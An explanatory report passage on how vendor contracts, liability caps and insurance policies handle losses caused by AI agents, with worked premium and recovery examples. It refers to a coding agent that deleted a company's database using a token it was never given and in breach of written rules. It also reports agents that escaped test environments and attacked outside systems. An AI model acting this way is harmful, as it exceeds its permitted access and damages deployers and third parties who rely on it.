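Trout uses the same distinction to predict where insurance can help. When an agent harms the vendor's own customer, the vendor already loses sales, so liability and insurance have less to add. The moral hazard from insurance also matters less, because an insured vendor still wants to keep its customers. When the agent harms an outsider, liability may be the only thing that makes the vendor pay for the harm.

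The line between harm to customers and harm to others is hard to draw for agents. Trout counts a coding agent's bug that shuts down a major technology platform as harm to a customer, because the platform's owner bought the agent. But most of the people affected would be the platform's users, who never dealt with the agent's vendor. Those users can respond only by leaving the platform, since only its owner can switch to another coding agent.

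The PocketOS deletion had the same structure. The rental businesses' anger would have reduced Anthropic's sales only if those businesses had left PocketOS or threatened to, PocketOS had dropped Cursor, and Cursor had steered its users towards another provider's model. Each of those companies might have had good reasons not to switch. Market pressure is therefore strongest on the company that deals directly with the victim, which may not be the one that can improve the agent.

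### Errors that customers can't see

Customers can punish a vendor only for faults they know about. Trout's review of the economic theory finds that the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further manufacturers fall short of the ideal level of care, and the more liability can help.

Suppose a deployer gives its agent 50,000 tasks a year. If the agent misquotes a price once in every 100 tasks, it will produce 500 wrong quotes, while a rival with half the error rate would produce 250. Any deployer that checks its quotes can tell the two apart. Rare destructive errors are harder to compare. An agent that makes one in every 100,000 tasks has a 61% chance of getting through the year without any, and a rival with half that rate has a 78% chance. A year without a destructive error is therefore almost no evidence of which agent the deployer has bought.

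Customers can learn from one another's accidents, as Polinsky and Shavell expect for widely sold products. An earlier customer's loss had not led Railway to close the gap in its deletion rules, but the publicity Crane attracted seems to have done so. Most victims can't attract as much attention as Crane did.

Competition doesn't reliably lead companies to spend the right amount on safety. According to the research that Trout reviews, a company's reputation can make up for what buyers can't see, but this works less well as the number of competitors grows. More competitors also mean fewer sales for each company, which leaves it less revenue to cover the fixed cost of safety research. But companies that sell close substitutes may try to win customers by outdoing one another on safety, and can even spend too much on it.

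A trustworthy certificate would let buyers compare agents without waiting for accidents. Trout thinks insurers are well placed to provide one. Once buyers can judge quality from a certificate or something similar, the theory no longer clearly predicts whether more liability would help.

### What the model providers promise

A contract could also protect customers who can't tell how rare destructive errors are, if the vendor promised to pay for every one. The largest model providers promise nothing like that in their published terms.

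Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses receive the company's models and their outputs "as is". Anthropic doesn't promise that outputs will be accurate, complete or free of errors, and leaves customers to decide when a person should review them. It excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and data, and limits its other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the loss. For services still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reduce the limit to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

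OpenAI also limits its liability to 12 months' fees. In the business contract it published in May 2025, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but not that their outputs would be accurate. A customer could recover more than the cap if it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI kept the 12-month cap in the version dated January 2026, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

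OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, now include a clause that makes customers responsible for what their agents do, share and buy. Customers must give the agents clear instructions and suitable limits, and review the agents' actions. If an agent makes a mistaken payment, the customer is supposed to raise it with the bank or payment provider. Anthropic's business terms contain no equivalent clause, though they make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

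Google Cloud disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, according to ConductAtlas's summary of its October 2026 terms. SaaSGuard (2026), an automated review of the company's terms, also quotes a liability cap of 12 months' fees.

The providers are much more generous about copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer paying business customers an indemnity if someone claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property rights, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies its liability cap to that promise. Microsoft made a similar commitment for its Copilot assistants in 2023. The promises have conditions. OpenAI, for example, won't pay if the customer ignored its safety features or should have known that the output was likely to infringe.

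| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None | None |
| General limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Claims covered by indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Indemnity for an agent's wrong actions | None | None | None |

The copyright promises show that providers will accept a large legal risk when it helps them sell. Providers chose the training data, and their customers had no way to check it. An agent's wrong actions, by contrast, depend partly on the access and instructions that the deployer gives it, so a provider that paid for all of them would also be covering losses caused by its customers' carelessness. But that doesn't justify paying almost nothing when the fault lies in the model.

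### Contracts that send claims back

Some terms shift losses from the provider to its customer even when the victim is an outsider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 contract, a customer that builds an application on its models must cover OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to that application. If a vendor builds a purchasing agent this way and an outsider harmed by the agent sues OpenAI and wins, OpenAI can ask the vendor to reimburse it. The contract's cap doesn't limit what the vendor owes. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its customers' duty to indemnify it to cover breaches of its terms that involve AI agents.

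Such clauses could partly undo the effect of a court ruling against a provider. A provider with a solvent vendor could lose the case and still have little financial reason to change the model. The provider would still bear the loss if the vendor couldn't pay, so it would have a reason to care which vendors build on its models.

Vendors pass the providers' disclaimers on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* identifies three software contracts that repeat Anthropic's warning not to rely on a model's factual statements without checking them. Some vendors offer less protection than the providers do. IPsoft, which sells AI software, disclaims accuracy and excludes claims that its AI's output infringes intellectual property rights.

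### What a capped claim is worth

Suppose a deployer pays a vendor $12,000 a year for an agent, with liability capped at 12 months' fees. The agent makes an error that costs the deployer $200,000. The deployer can recover at most $12,000, or 6% of its loss. In the earlier example, recovery had to reach 60% for the $600,000 fix to pay for itself.

Even 6% is optimistic, because the deployer would first have to show that the vendor had broken a promise or been careless, which is hard when the vendor promised so little. If the loss consisted of deleted data and missed sales, terms like Anthropic's would exclude most of it before the cap applied. The cap also limits how much the vendor can pass on to the model provider, because a vendor that owes $12,000 can pass on only $12,000.

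The incentive can disappear altogether when the same deployer suffers repeated errors. If all ten destructive errors in the earlier example hit one deployer, it would lose $2 million and still recover only $12,000. With the fix, it would suffer five errors and lose $1 million, but the vendor would still owe $12,000, so the fix would save the vendor nothing under the contract.

A vendor with many customers has a stronger reason to act, just as a model provider does. The vendor would break even if the $600,000 fix prevented one such loss at each of fifty customers and each would otherwise have claimed the full $12,000.

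Under standard terms, lost business is a bigger threat to the vendor than these claims. When a customer leaves, the vendor loses $12,000 of revenue in the first year, as much as it would have paid on a successful claim. If the customer would have stayed for five years, the vendor loses $60,000, less what it saves by no longer serving that customer. But the threat depends on what customers can see, since few will cancel over an error they haven't yet suffered or heard about.

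### How common these terms are

The best available counts come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Its 2025 figures compare a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for online software generally. Mack published them in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, through CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology.

| Term | AI contracts | Online software generally |
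|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Software companies were capping their liability long before they sold agents, and AI vendors are only slightly more likely to do so. The bigger difference is in what the vendor promises. A customer whose agent doesn't work as described is much less likely than a customer with ordinary software to have a contract that promised it would.

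Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so the protection that the largest providers offer may be unusual in the wider market.

These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. TermScout drew on a collection of thousands of technology contracts, but Mack doesn't state how many were with AI vendors, how TermScout chose them or how many concerned agents. The figures also don't show how large the caps are, since a cap of 12 months' fees and a cap of ten times that amount are counted the same way. TermScout sells certificates for fair contracts, so it benefits if people think many contracts are unfair, although that doesn't make its counts wrong.

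### What large buyers ask for

Large buyers don't have to accept standard terms. In *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, Shelkey (2026) reports that sophisticated customers are asking for promises about performance, rights to audit the vendor and liability tied to results. Shelkey, who leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, sees more deals with accuracy thresholds and requirements to correct bad outputs. Vendors resist some of these demands, but terms are slowly shifting in customers' favor, at least where AI does critical work.

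Another law firm, Mayer Brown, sets out what such a contract might contain in *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026). The paper concerns integrators, the consultants and technology firms that build agents for a client out of other companies' models and tools. Both firms advise on many of these deals, but neither gives figures on how often buyers get what they ask for.

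**Accuracy targets.** A contract can set a minimum standard for the agent's work, often called a service level. Mayer Brown suggests measuring how often the agent completes a task, hands it to a person, uses its tools reliably or leaves work that someone has to redo. The firm recommends testing the agent on an agreed set of tasks and judging the overall results, because an agent may handle the same task differently each time.

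Such tests work well for common errors but can easily miss rare ones. In a test of 1,000 tasks, an agent that makes a destructive error once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of making none, and an agent that makes them ten times as often still has a 90% chance. A buyer would need about 300,000 tasks without a destructive error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

A vendor can also meet the target without making the agent safer. It could tune the agent to the agreed tasks, or fix many trivial errors and leave a few disastrous ones, since an accuracy score usually counts all errors equally. Rewarding a low rate of handoffs to people could make the agent less safe. If an agent had stopped to ask before deleting PocketOS's volume, that would have counted as a handoff, whereas a lucky guess would have counted as a success. Buyers can reduce these problems by keeping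 some test tasks secret and setting a separate limit for destructive errors.

Mayer Brown describes contracts that set a higher limit, or "super cap", for particular kinds of loss. In the $200,000 example, the cap would have to be $120,000, ten times the annual fee, for the vendor to bear 60% of the loss. Even then, the vendor might owe nothing if the contract still excluded lost data.

A small vendor may also promise more than it could pay. If 1,000 customers each had a liability cap of $120,000, a single flaw that affected all of them could cost the vendor $120 million, ten times its annual revenue from those customers. A generous cap from such a vendor might show confidence in its agent or only that the vendor has little to lose.

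**Audit rights.** OpenAI's May 2025 contract entitled customers to one report a year from an independent auditor, covering security but not accuracy. Mayer Brown wants buyers of agents to get far more, including logs of the agent's actions and tool use, its instructions, the model version and signs that its performance is changing, and to keep that access for a time after the contract ends.

These records can supply the proof needed for a claim, but they don't make the vendor pay. They are useful only if they're complete and somebody reads them. If the clause is loosely worded, a vendor could satisfy it with a dashboard of averages that would hardly show a single deleted database.

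The parties to a contract can limit an agent's authority by specifying which systems it may reach, what it may do there and who can suspend it. If the vendor has promised to keep the agent within those limits, the buyer may need to prove only that the agent crossed them, not that the vendor was careless. This could make it easier to claim for an error like the PocketOS one than it would be under negligence law.

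A vendor can protect itself by drafting the limits broadly, or by requiring human approval for so many steps that staff stop reading the requests. It could then blame whoever approved the step that caused the harm. A technical barrier is better than a written limit, as PocketOS learned when its agent broke written rules.

Some customer service vendors charge for each case their agent resolves instead of for access. How well this rewards reliability depends on how the contract defines "resolved". If a case counts as resolved whenever the customer doesn't ask for a person, the vendor also gets paid when customers give up or believe a wrong answer.

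Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot could easily have passed that test, because the chatbot's answer was clear but false. If Air Canada had been paying its supplier C$1 per resolved case, the supplier might have earned C$1 for a conversation that cost the airline C$812.02. Refunding that dollar later would have covered about 0.1% of the loss. A buyer can wait a few weeks before counting a case as resolved, have people check a sample of the answers, or charge the vendor a penalty for serious errors. Only the penalty would make the vendor bear much of the cost of a rare, expensive mistake.

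Paying for speed can have similar effects. Mayer Brown gives the example of a company that saves $100 a month for every second it cuts from a process and pays the integrator $50 of that as a bonus. The integrator could earn the bonus by removing a check that takes ten seconds and prevents an error once a year.

**Performance guarantees.** A vendor can promise to pay the customer if its agent misses a target, such as a 20% fall in errors, and in some cases an insurer backs the promise. But if the vendor measures the starting error rate during an unusually bad quarter, errors may fall by 20% without any improvement in the agent.

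The vendor can also argue that the customer caused the shortfall by supplying poor data or delaying a decision. This is sometimes true, because the agent's performance depends on the customer. Mayer Brown recommends requiring an integrator to report such a problem promptly, keep working around it and show by a proper investigation that it caused the failure.

### Who gives way in a negotiation

Mayer Brown proposes that whoever controls a decision should bear more of the liability for the risk it creates. Integrators accept some responsibility for how they configure an agent but resist guaranteeing models and tools that other companies control. In the deals Mayer Brown describes, the client signs a separate contract with the model provider. A bank could therefore get strong promises from its integrator without any change to the provider's standard terms.

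That arrangement would still be useful, because the integrator can restrict the agent's access, add an approval step and arrange backups. But it can't retrain the model. Somebody would have to negotiate with the provider directly for that, and Mayer Brown describes AI providers' indemnities as typically narrow and heavily conditioned.

Small customers can sometimes benefit from a large customer's contract. If a bank's contract made a vendor liable for $5 million in losses, the vendor might find the $600,000 fix worthwhile for that customer alone. It would probably also release the improved agent to customers paying $12,000 a year, since doing so would cost little more. These small customers would gain nothing if the vendor instead met the bank's demands with a special configuration or extra staff to supervise the bank's agent.

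### The contract data that would settle it

Published terms show what a customer gets by clicking "I agree", but not what large buyers have signed, and vendors are most likely to have accepted real liability in those contracts. Anthropic mentions uncapped indemnities in its stock market filing, but this may refer only to its standard intellectual property indemnity, which has no cap, so the filing doesn't prove that Anthropic has agreed to pay for agents' mistakes.

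A useful study would sample signed agent contracts and record the size of the customer, the annual fee, the liability cap as a multiple of that fee, and the losses the contract excludes. It would record the vendor's promises separately from the model provider's. If most large contracts had caps near ten times the annual fee and covered lost data, contracts would put much more pressure on vendors than the standard terms suggest.

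Researchers would also need to know what vendors pay in practice. A liability cap that no customer reaches may matter less than a refund that the vendor grants without argument. Records of refunds, credits and settlements would show how much of customers' losses vendors cover, and cancellation rates after serious errors would show how readily customers leave over them. Vendors hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it.

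The hardest step would be showing that the contracts changed the agents' behaviour. A vendor that already has a reliable agent can offer a guarantee more cheaply, so guaranteed agents might make fewer errors even if the guarantees changed nothing. A more convincing study would follow vendors over time and compare the change in destructive errors after some accepted more liability with the change at vendors that kept their old terms. If errors fell only for the customers with the better contracts, the vendors had probably added safeguards for those customers, whereas a fall for all customers would mean the contracts had probably led the vendors to improve the agent itself.

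## What AI insurance covers and excludes

Standard contracts leave most of the cost of an agent's error with the deployer. The deployer may be able to pass that cost to an insurer, depending on how its policies treat AI. Most older policies don't mention AI but may still cover an agent's mistakes, which the industry calls silent coverage. Other policies now contain an exclusion for AI losses. A few provide affirmative coverage, which expressly names and prices AI losses.

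### What older policies would have paid PocketOS

Suppose PocketOS had held the four kinds of business policy most likely to apply, and none of them mentioned AI.

PocketOS would probably have tried its cyber policy first. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that most cyber policies are written for security events, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server. An agent can cause a loss without one, especially when it uses access the company deliberately gave it. PocketOS is a borderline case because nobody broke in, but nobody had given the agent the token either. PocketOS could call that unauthorized access, and the insurer could reply that the agent was PocketOS's own tool, working on its behalf.

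Many cyber insurers also sell optional cover for system failures, which pays for some accidental outages. This cover would have suited PocketOS better. It usually begins after a waiting period of several hours, and the PocketOS disruption lasted more than thirty hours.

Technology errors and omissions insurance, a type of professional liability cover, pays when customers claim a company's service failed and cost them money. It is the closest match for the rental businesses' lost morning, if they had a valid legal claim. Chubb, a large insurer, advises buyers to check whether an AI-generated error falls within a policy's definition of "professional services". PocketOS could argue that the agent's error did, because the agent was working on the software PocketOS supplied to these customers. But the policy wouldn't pay for PocketOS's own rebuilding work.

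General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The standard American form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it would almost certainly pay nothing for a deleted database. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when somebody sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. An investor might have accused Crane of leaving a powerful token exposed, but a rental business with missing bookings would have had little reason to sue Crane personally.

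| Policy | Usual trigger | PocketOS's own losses | Rental businesses' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Security event, or system failure if included | Arguable | Arguable |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customer's claim that a service failed | No | Probably, if the claim is valid |
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, defamation | No | No |
| Directors' and officers' | Claim against the company's leaders | No | Unlikely |

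One AI incident can trigger several policies at once, and Chubb expects disputes over which of them should pay. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the company might claim on its crime policy, but the insurer might dispute whether an AI system's output counts as an "instruction".

Silent coverage also weakens customers' incentive to be careful. An insurer that hasn't noticed it covers agents won't ask how customers supervise them, so it can't charge careful customers less. Customers still have some hope that the insurer will pay, which creates moral hazard without the checks that might offset it.

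### How much cover is silent

Trout and colleagues state that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. This estimate, usually credited to AIUC, is the most widely quoted figure about the market, but it is poorly supported. Their report cites a fact sheet from the insurance broker Aon and doesn't explain how anyone measured the exposure. According to the report's bibliography, they consulted the fact sheet in December 2025, three months before the date they give for the figure.

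AIUC sells AI insurance and Aon earns money by arranging it, so both benefit if companies worry about their existing policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, which relays a Financial Times story, reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani responded that legal liabilities had held back the use of AI at larger companies, which may be true but doesn't support the 90% figure.

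The general picture is still plausible because few companies have bought AI insurance, so most of whatever cover exists must come from older policies. RAND's study of insurers' filings also found that most of the filings did not mention AI, though one of its two authors contributed to AIUC's report. This may already be changing for professional liability. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers in that market moved from not mentioning AI towards either expressly covering it or excluding it absolutely.

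Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much insurers would pay, because silent coverage is only a possibility until an insurer accepts a claim or a court rules on one. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused losses under policies written without hacking in mind, Lloyd's required insurers to state in their property policies whether cyber losses were covered. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a deadline for insurers to do the same for AI.

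### The January 2026 exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that American insurers can adopt. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to policies for harm caused by a company's products or finished work, and removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage.

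The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes any machine-learning system that is "trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text and code. It applies to both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that moves money. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) separates the two risks, because a system that only produces information usually does harm when a person relies on it, whereas an agent can cause the loss by itself. Trout and colleagues think the ISO definition works well enough for an exclusion, but suggest that policies designed to cover AI should distinguish agents from simpler systems.

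These exclusions would have made no difference to PocketOS, because general liability insurance was never likely to pay for its database. They matter more to a restaurant whose agent wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, or to a company whose AI system defames a competitor.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, it excludes losses from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". A company could lose cover for a loss that arose from a supplier's use of AI. If PocketOS's errors and omissions policy had contained this exclusion, the company would have lost the cover that best fitted the rental businesses' claims.

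### How many insurers use them

Many large insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to remove AI-related damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025) adds AIG and Great American to the list, and Trout and colleagues mention Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance.

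Approval allows insurers to use an exclusion but doesn't require them to. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability and errors and omissions insurance. A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but Testudo sells cover to replace what those exclusions remove.

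Competition among insurers may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive now that AI is part of nearly every business operation. McMullin also knew of no leading case on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

An exclusion can make a company more careful. In the earlier example, a company with full cover and a premium that never changed would save nothing by buying the $600,000 fix. If the insurer excluded AI losses and the company had to pay them all itself, the fix would save it $1 million. But the insurer would then have no reason to inspect the company's agents, and victims might collect nothing from a company with little money.

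### Cyber insurers are mostly rewriting, not excluding

Cyber insurers have instead been re-examining their definitions. Claims Journal links this to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction, though nobody reported any damage. A company attacked this way has suffered an intrusion, but it is unclear whether an AI system that nobody told to attack counts as an attacker.

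Reuters interviewed eight executives, as well as analysts, and found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. That should help a company whose agent lets in a hacker, but it may not help one whose agent deletes a database with a valid token, because the deletion may not count as a conventional cyber incident.

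Some insurers are also discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many organizations. Another would treat an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent was working as designed. The second exclusion could remove cover for many of the errors that deployers most want to insure, so a policy that generally covers AI could still offer little cover for an agent's bad decisions.

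These findings are consistent with the spread of exclusions in other types of insurance, because the policies are meant to cover different risks. General liability insurers never intended to cover software errors, whereas cyber insurers would have little to sell if they excluded a growing share of digital losses.

### Policies written for AI

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic survey of the new products. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers specialize in different losses. Three people classified each combination separately and then settled their disagreements. The researchers worked mainly from public materials because insurers generally don't publish their full policy wording. If a product page mentioned false AI outputs, for example, they counted these as covered.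 They call the result an upper bound on the cover available and expect that a stricter test would find much less.

| Seller | Main focus | Other known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Models that perform worse than promised | Sold since 2018 |
| Armilla | False outputs and broader AI liability | Launched in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's |
| AIUC | Errors by AI agents | Combined with certification under AIUC-1 |
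| Testudo | Outsiders' claims over AI outputs | Planned through Lloyd's; no cover for AI developers or vendors |
| CFC | Intellectual property and technology errors | Adds AI wording to existing policies |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks | Added to a cyber policy |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems | Takes part in a scheme for Uber's autonomous vehicles |

Standalone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook*, published by an anonymous website called State of AI, puts Armilla's limit at $25 million. Such limits would be ample for a company like PocketOS, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

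Testudo's plans, as Independent Agent described them before the launch, show how narrow a specialist policy can be. The policy would cover legal claims by outsiders for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, infringement of intellectual property and accidental disclosure of data. It would be a claims-made policy, which covers claims that arrive while it is in force, even if the error happened earlier. A company that let the policy lapse could therefore have no cover for later claims about past errors.

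If PocketOS had held such a policy, it might have covered the rental businesses' financial losses, provided a delete command counts as an AI "output". It wouldn't have paid for PocketOS's own work. A Munich Re performance policy would also be a poor fit, because one deletion barely changes an agent's average performance. Coalition's cover would apply only if an attacker were involved.

Testudo planned not to insure AI developers and vendors because their technology errors and omissions policies already covered them. If insurers add an exclusion like Berkley's to those policies, a vendor could lose that coverage and be unable to buy a replacement from Testudo.

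The company that sells a policy may not be the one that pays the claims. Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, and Testudo planned to become one. A coverholder can agree policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, who provide most or all of the money. This weakens the argument that insurers will examine agents closely because mistakes cost them money, since the firm that judges the risk may earn its commission either way. The insurers can still withdraw their backing if claims are too high. Testudo also promised customers that it wouldn't carry out invasive audits. Sceptics of AI insurance had predicted that competition would lead to this.

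AIUC has insured ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents. ElevenLabs makes its own speech technology, but the language model that decides what an agent says can come from another company. If an agent gave a caller a false refund policy, the mistake would probably have begun in the language model. ElevenLabs' protection would then depend on whether its insurance covered failures of a model it didn't train.

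### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude some failures for now, including false outputs, outages and systemic defects in the model supplied by a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Their reason is accumulation risk, which no single customer can control. They don't report how many policies already contain this exclusion.

An exclusion for errors that begin in the underlying model would, if applied broadly, remove much of the cover companies want to buy. Armilla and others advertise cover for false outputs, and most of an agent's false outputs begin there. Such an exclusion could remove cover for errors like the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented.

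It would also be hard to apply. Trout and colleagues concede that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a mistake in how the customer set up the agent. The PocketOS deletion involved both, since the model guessed and the company had left a token where the model could access it. To get paid, PocketOS would have had to argue that its own misplaced token was the real cause. The rental businesses could then have used that argument against PocketOS in court.

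Suppose a deployer's agent causes $2 million of losses a year, $1.2 million from the model and $800,000 from the deployer's setup. New guardrails would prevent $400,000 of the setup losses, and switching to a more reliable model would prevent $600,000 of the model losses. The table shows what the deployer would save each year, before subtracting the cost of either improvement.

| Insurance | New guardrails | More reliable model |
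|---|---|---|
| Full cover, premium never changes | $0 | $0 |
| Full cover, premium matches the risk | $400,000 in premiums | $600,000 in premiums |
| Model failures excluded, premium matches the remaining risk | $400,000 in premiums | $600,000 in uninsured losses |

When a policy excludes the model's failures, the deployer can lower its premium by adding guardrails but not by choosing a better model. The premium therefore gives the company that trains the model no incentive to improve it. The insurer also won't try to recover money from that company, because the insurer hasn't paid for the model's failures.

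### Whether deployers would choose safer models anyway

The deployer in the example still has a reason to switch models, because switching would avoid $600,000 in losses that its policy no longer covers. This is a stronger incentive than full cover at a fixed premium would provide. If enough deployers and vendors switched, the provider of the less reliable model would lose sales and have a reason to improve it, even though the exclusion removes the insurer's signal to the provider.

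When errors are rare, a customer learns little about a model's reliability from its own use, as the earlier example of a deployer with 50,000 tasks a year showed. An insurer could learn much more. Suppose it covered 100 such deployers using a model that makes one destructive error in 100,000 tasks, and another 100 using a model with half that rate. In a year, it would expect about 50 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. If the models were equally reliable, a gap that wide would occur less than 1% of the time. But an insurer that excludes model failures has little reason to compare them.

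Testing could give customers some of the same information. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results differed greatly, apparently because the models had different safeguards. This suggests that outsiders can measure some differences in risk between models, although reproducing a book is a very different kind of failure from deleting a database.

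The exclusion can also reduce how much guardrails lower the premium. Requiring a person to approve deletions prevents losses from a bad model as well as from a careless setup, but the premium would reflect only the reduction in setup losses. A narrower exclusion that applied only when the same model failure hit many customers at once would avoid much of this problem. The insurer would still pay for ordinary model errors and could charge less for agents built on models that make fewer of them. The systemic exclusion that some cyber insurers are discussing could work this way.

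### The claims data that would settle it

Allianz has warned that insurers record many AI losses under other labels, so insurers would first need to identify the claims that involve an agent. For each claim, researchers would want to know which policy the customer claimed under, whether an intruder was involved, and whether the insurer paid, refused or settled. If insurers paid a high share of claims for errors that involved no intruder, that would show that silent coverage is worth more than its critics think.

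American regulators could measure the rest of the market by requiring insurers to report AI policies separately, as they already do for cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues propose collecting the number of policies, the premiums and the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. A count of policies with each exclusion would also be useful, since approvals of exclusions don't show how many customers have lost cover.

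Testing the effect on model providers would require records of the model and its version, the agent's permissions and guardrails, and the number of tasks the agent performed. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. Someone with no stake in the claim should decide whether the model or the setup caused the loss, because a policy that excludes losses caused by the upstream model gives the insurer a reason to blame the model and the customer a reason to blame the setup.

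Researchers could test how much the choice of model affects claims by following deployers that changed models but kept the same permissions and guardrails. This would be a stronger test than comparing claims across models, because careful companies may both choose safer models and supervise them better. Researchers could then check whether customers whose policies exclude model failures switch to safer models more often than customers with full cover. They could also check whether model providers that lose those customers then reduce their models' errors.

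## Whether premiums follow an agent's behaviour

If an insurer charges less when a customer's agent makes fewer errors, the customer has a reason to pay for improvements. If the premium depends only on the customer's revenue, the insurer keeps the savings from fewer errors, as Schwarcz and Wolff expect. Agents have little claims history, so an insurer that wants to reward reliability has to measure how the agent behaves now.

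### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a simplified formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a vendor wants to insure an agent that handles 2 million tasks a year for banks. The table builds up the premium one term at a time, with invented numbers.

| Term | What it measures | Value | Result so far |
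|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of one loss | $50,000 | – |
| Probability | Losses per task | 1 in 100,000 | $0.50 per task |
| Exposure | Tasks per year | 2 million | $1,000,000 |
| System features | The agent's design and safeguards | 0.9 | $900,000 |
| Sector | The kind of business it works in | 1.2 | $1,080,000 |
| Accumulation loading | Chance of losses at many customers at once | 1.25 | $1,350,000 |
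| Profit margin | Insurer's share of the premium | 10% | $1,500,000 |

The vendor expects 20 losses a year, costing $1 million in total. Good safeguards lower the price by 10%, and working for banks raises it by 20%, because a mistake there can also bring in regulators. The formula leaves out the insurer's running costs, which a real premium would also have to cover.

If the vendor halves the failure rate, its premium falls from $1.5 million to $750,000, so a fix that costs $500,000 a year would pay for itself. If the insurer instead charges 1.5% of revenue, a vendor with revenue of $100 million also pays $1.5 million, but the fix doesn't lower its premium.

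The formula probably overstates the saving, because it applies the accumulation loading as a multiplier. In the example, the loading adds $300,000 to the premium, and halving the agent's failure rate halves that too. But adding an approval step does not fix a flaw in a model that thousands of other companies use. If the insurer charged a fixed $300,000 for accumulation risk, the approval step would save $600,000.

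The insurer also has to avoid discounting the premium twice for the same safeguard. If an approval step already lowers the failure rate in tests, a further discount for having one would make the premium too low. Trout and colleagues intend the system features term for characteristics whose effect on risk is hard to measure exactly.

### Where the numbers come from

Insurers can estimate the severity of claims partly from what human mistakes cost. A false statement about a competitor, for example, may cost about the same whether an employee or a chatbot wrote it. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record costs, so insurers' own claims files are more useful. Red-teaming can help them assess the worst cases. If an agent under sustained attack refuses to release customer data or make unauthorized payments, the insurer has less reason to fear a very large claim.

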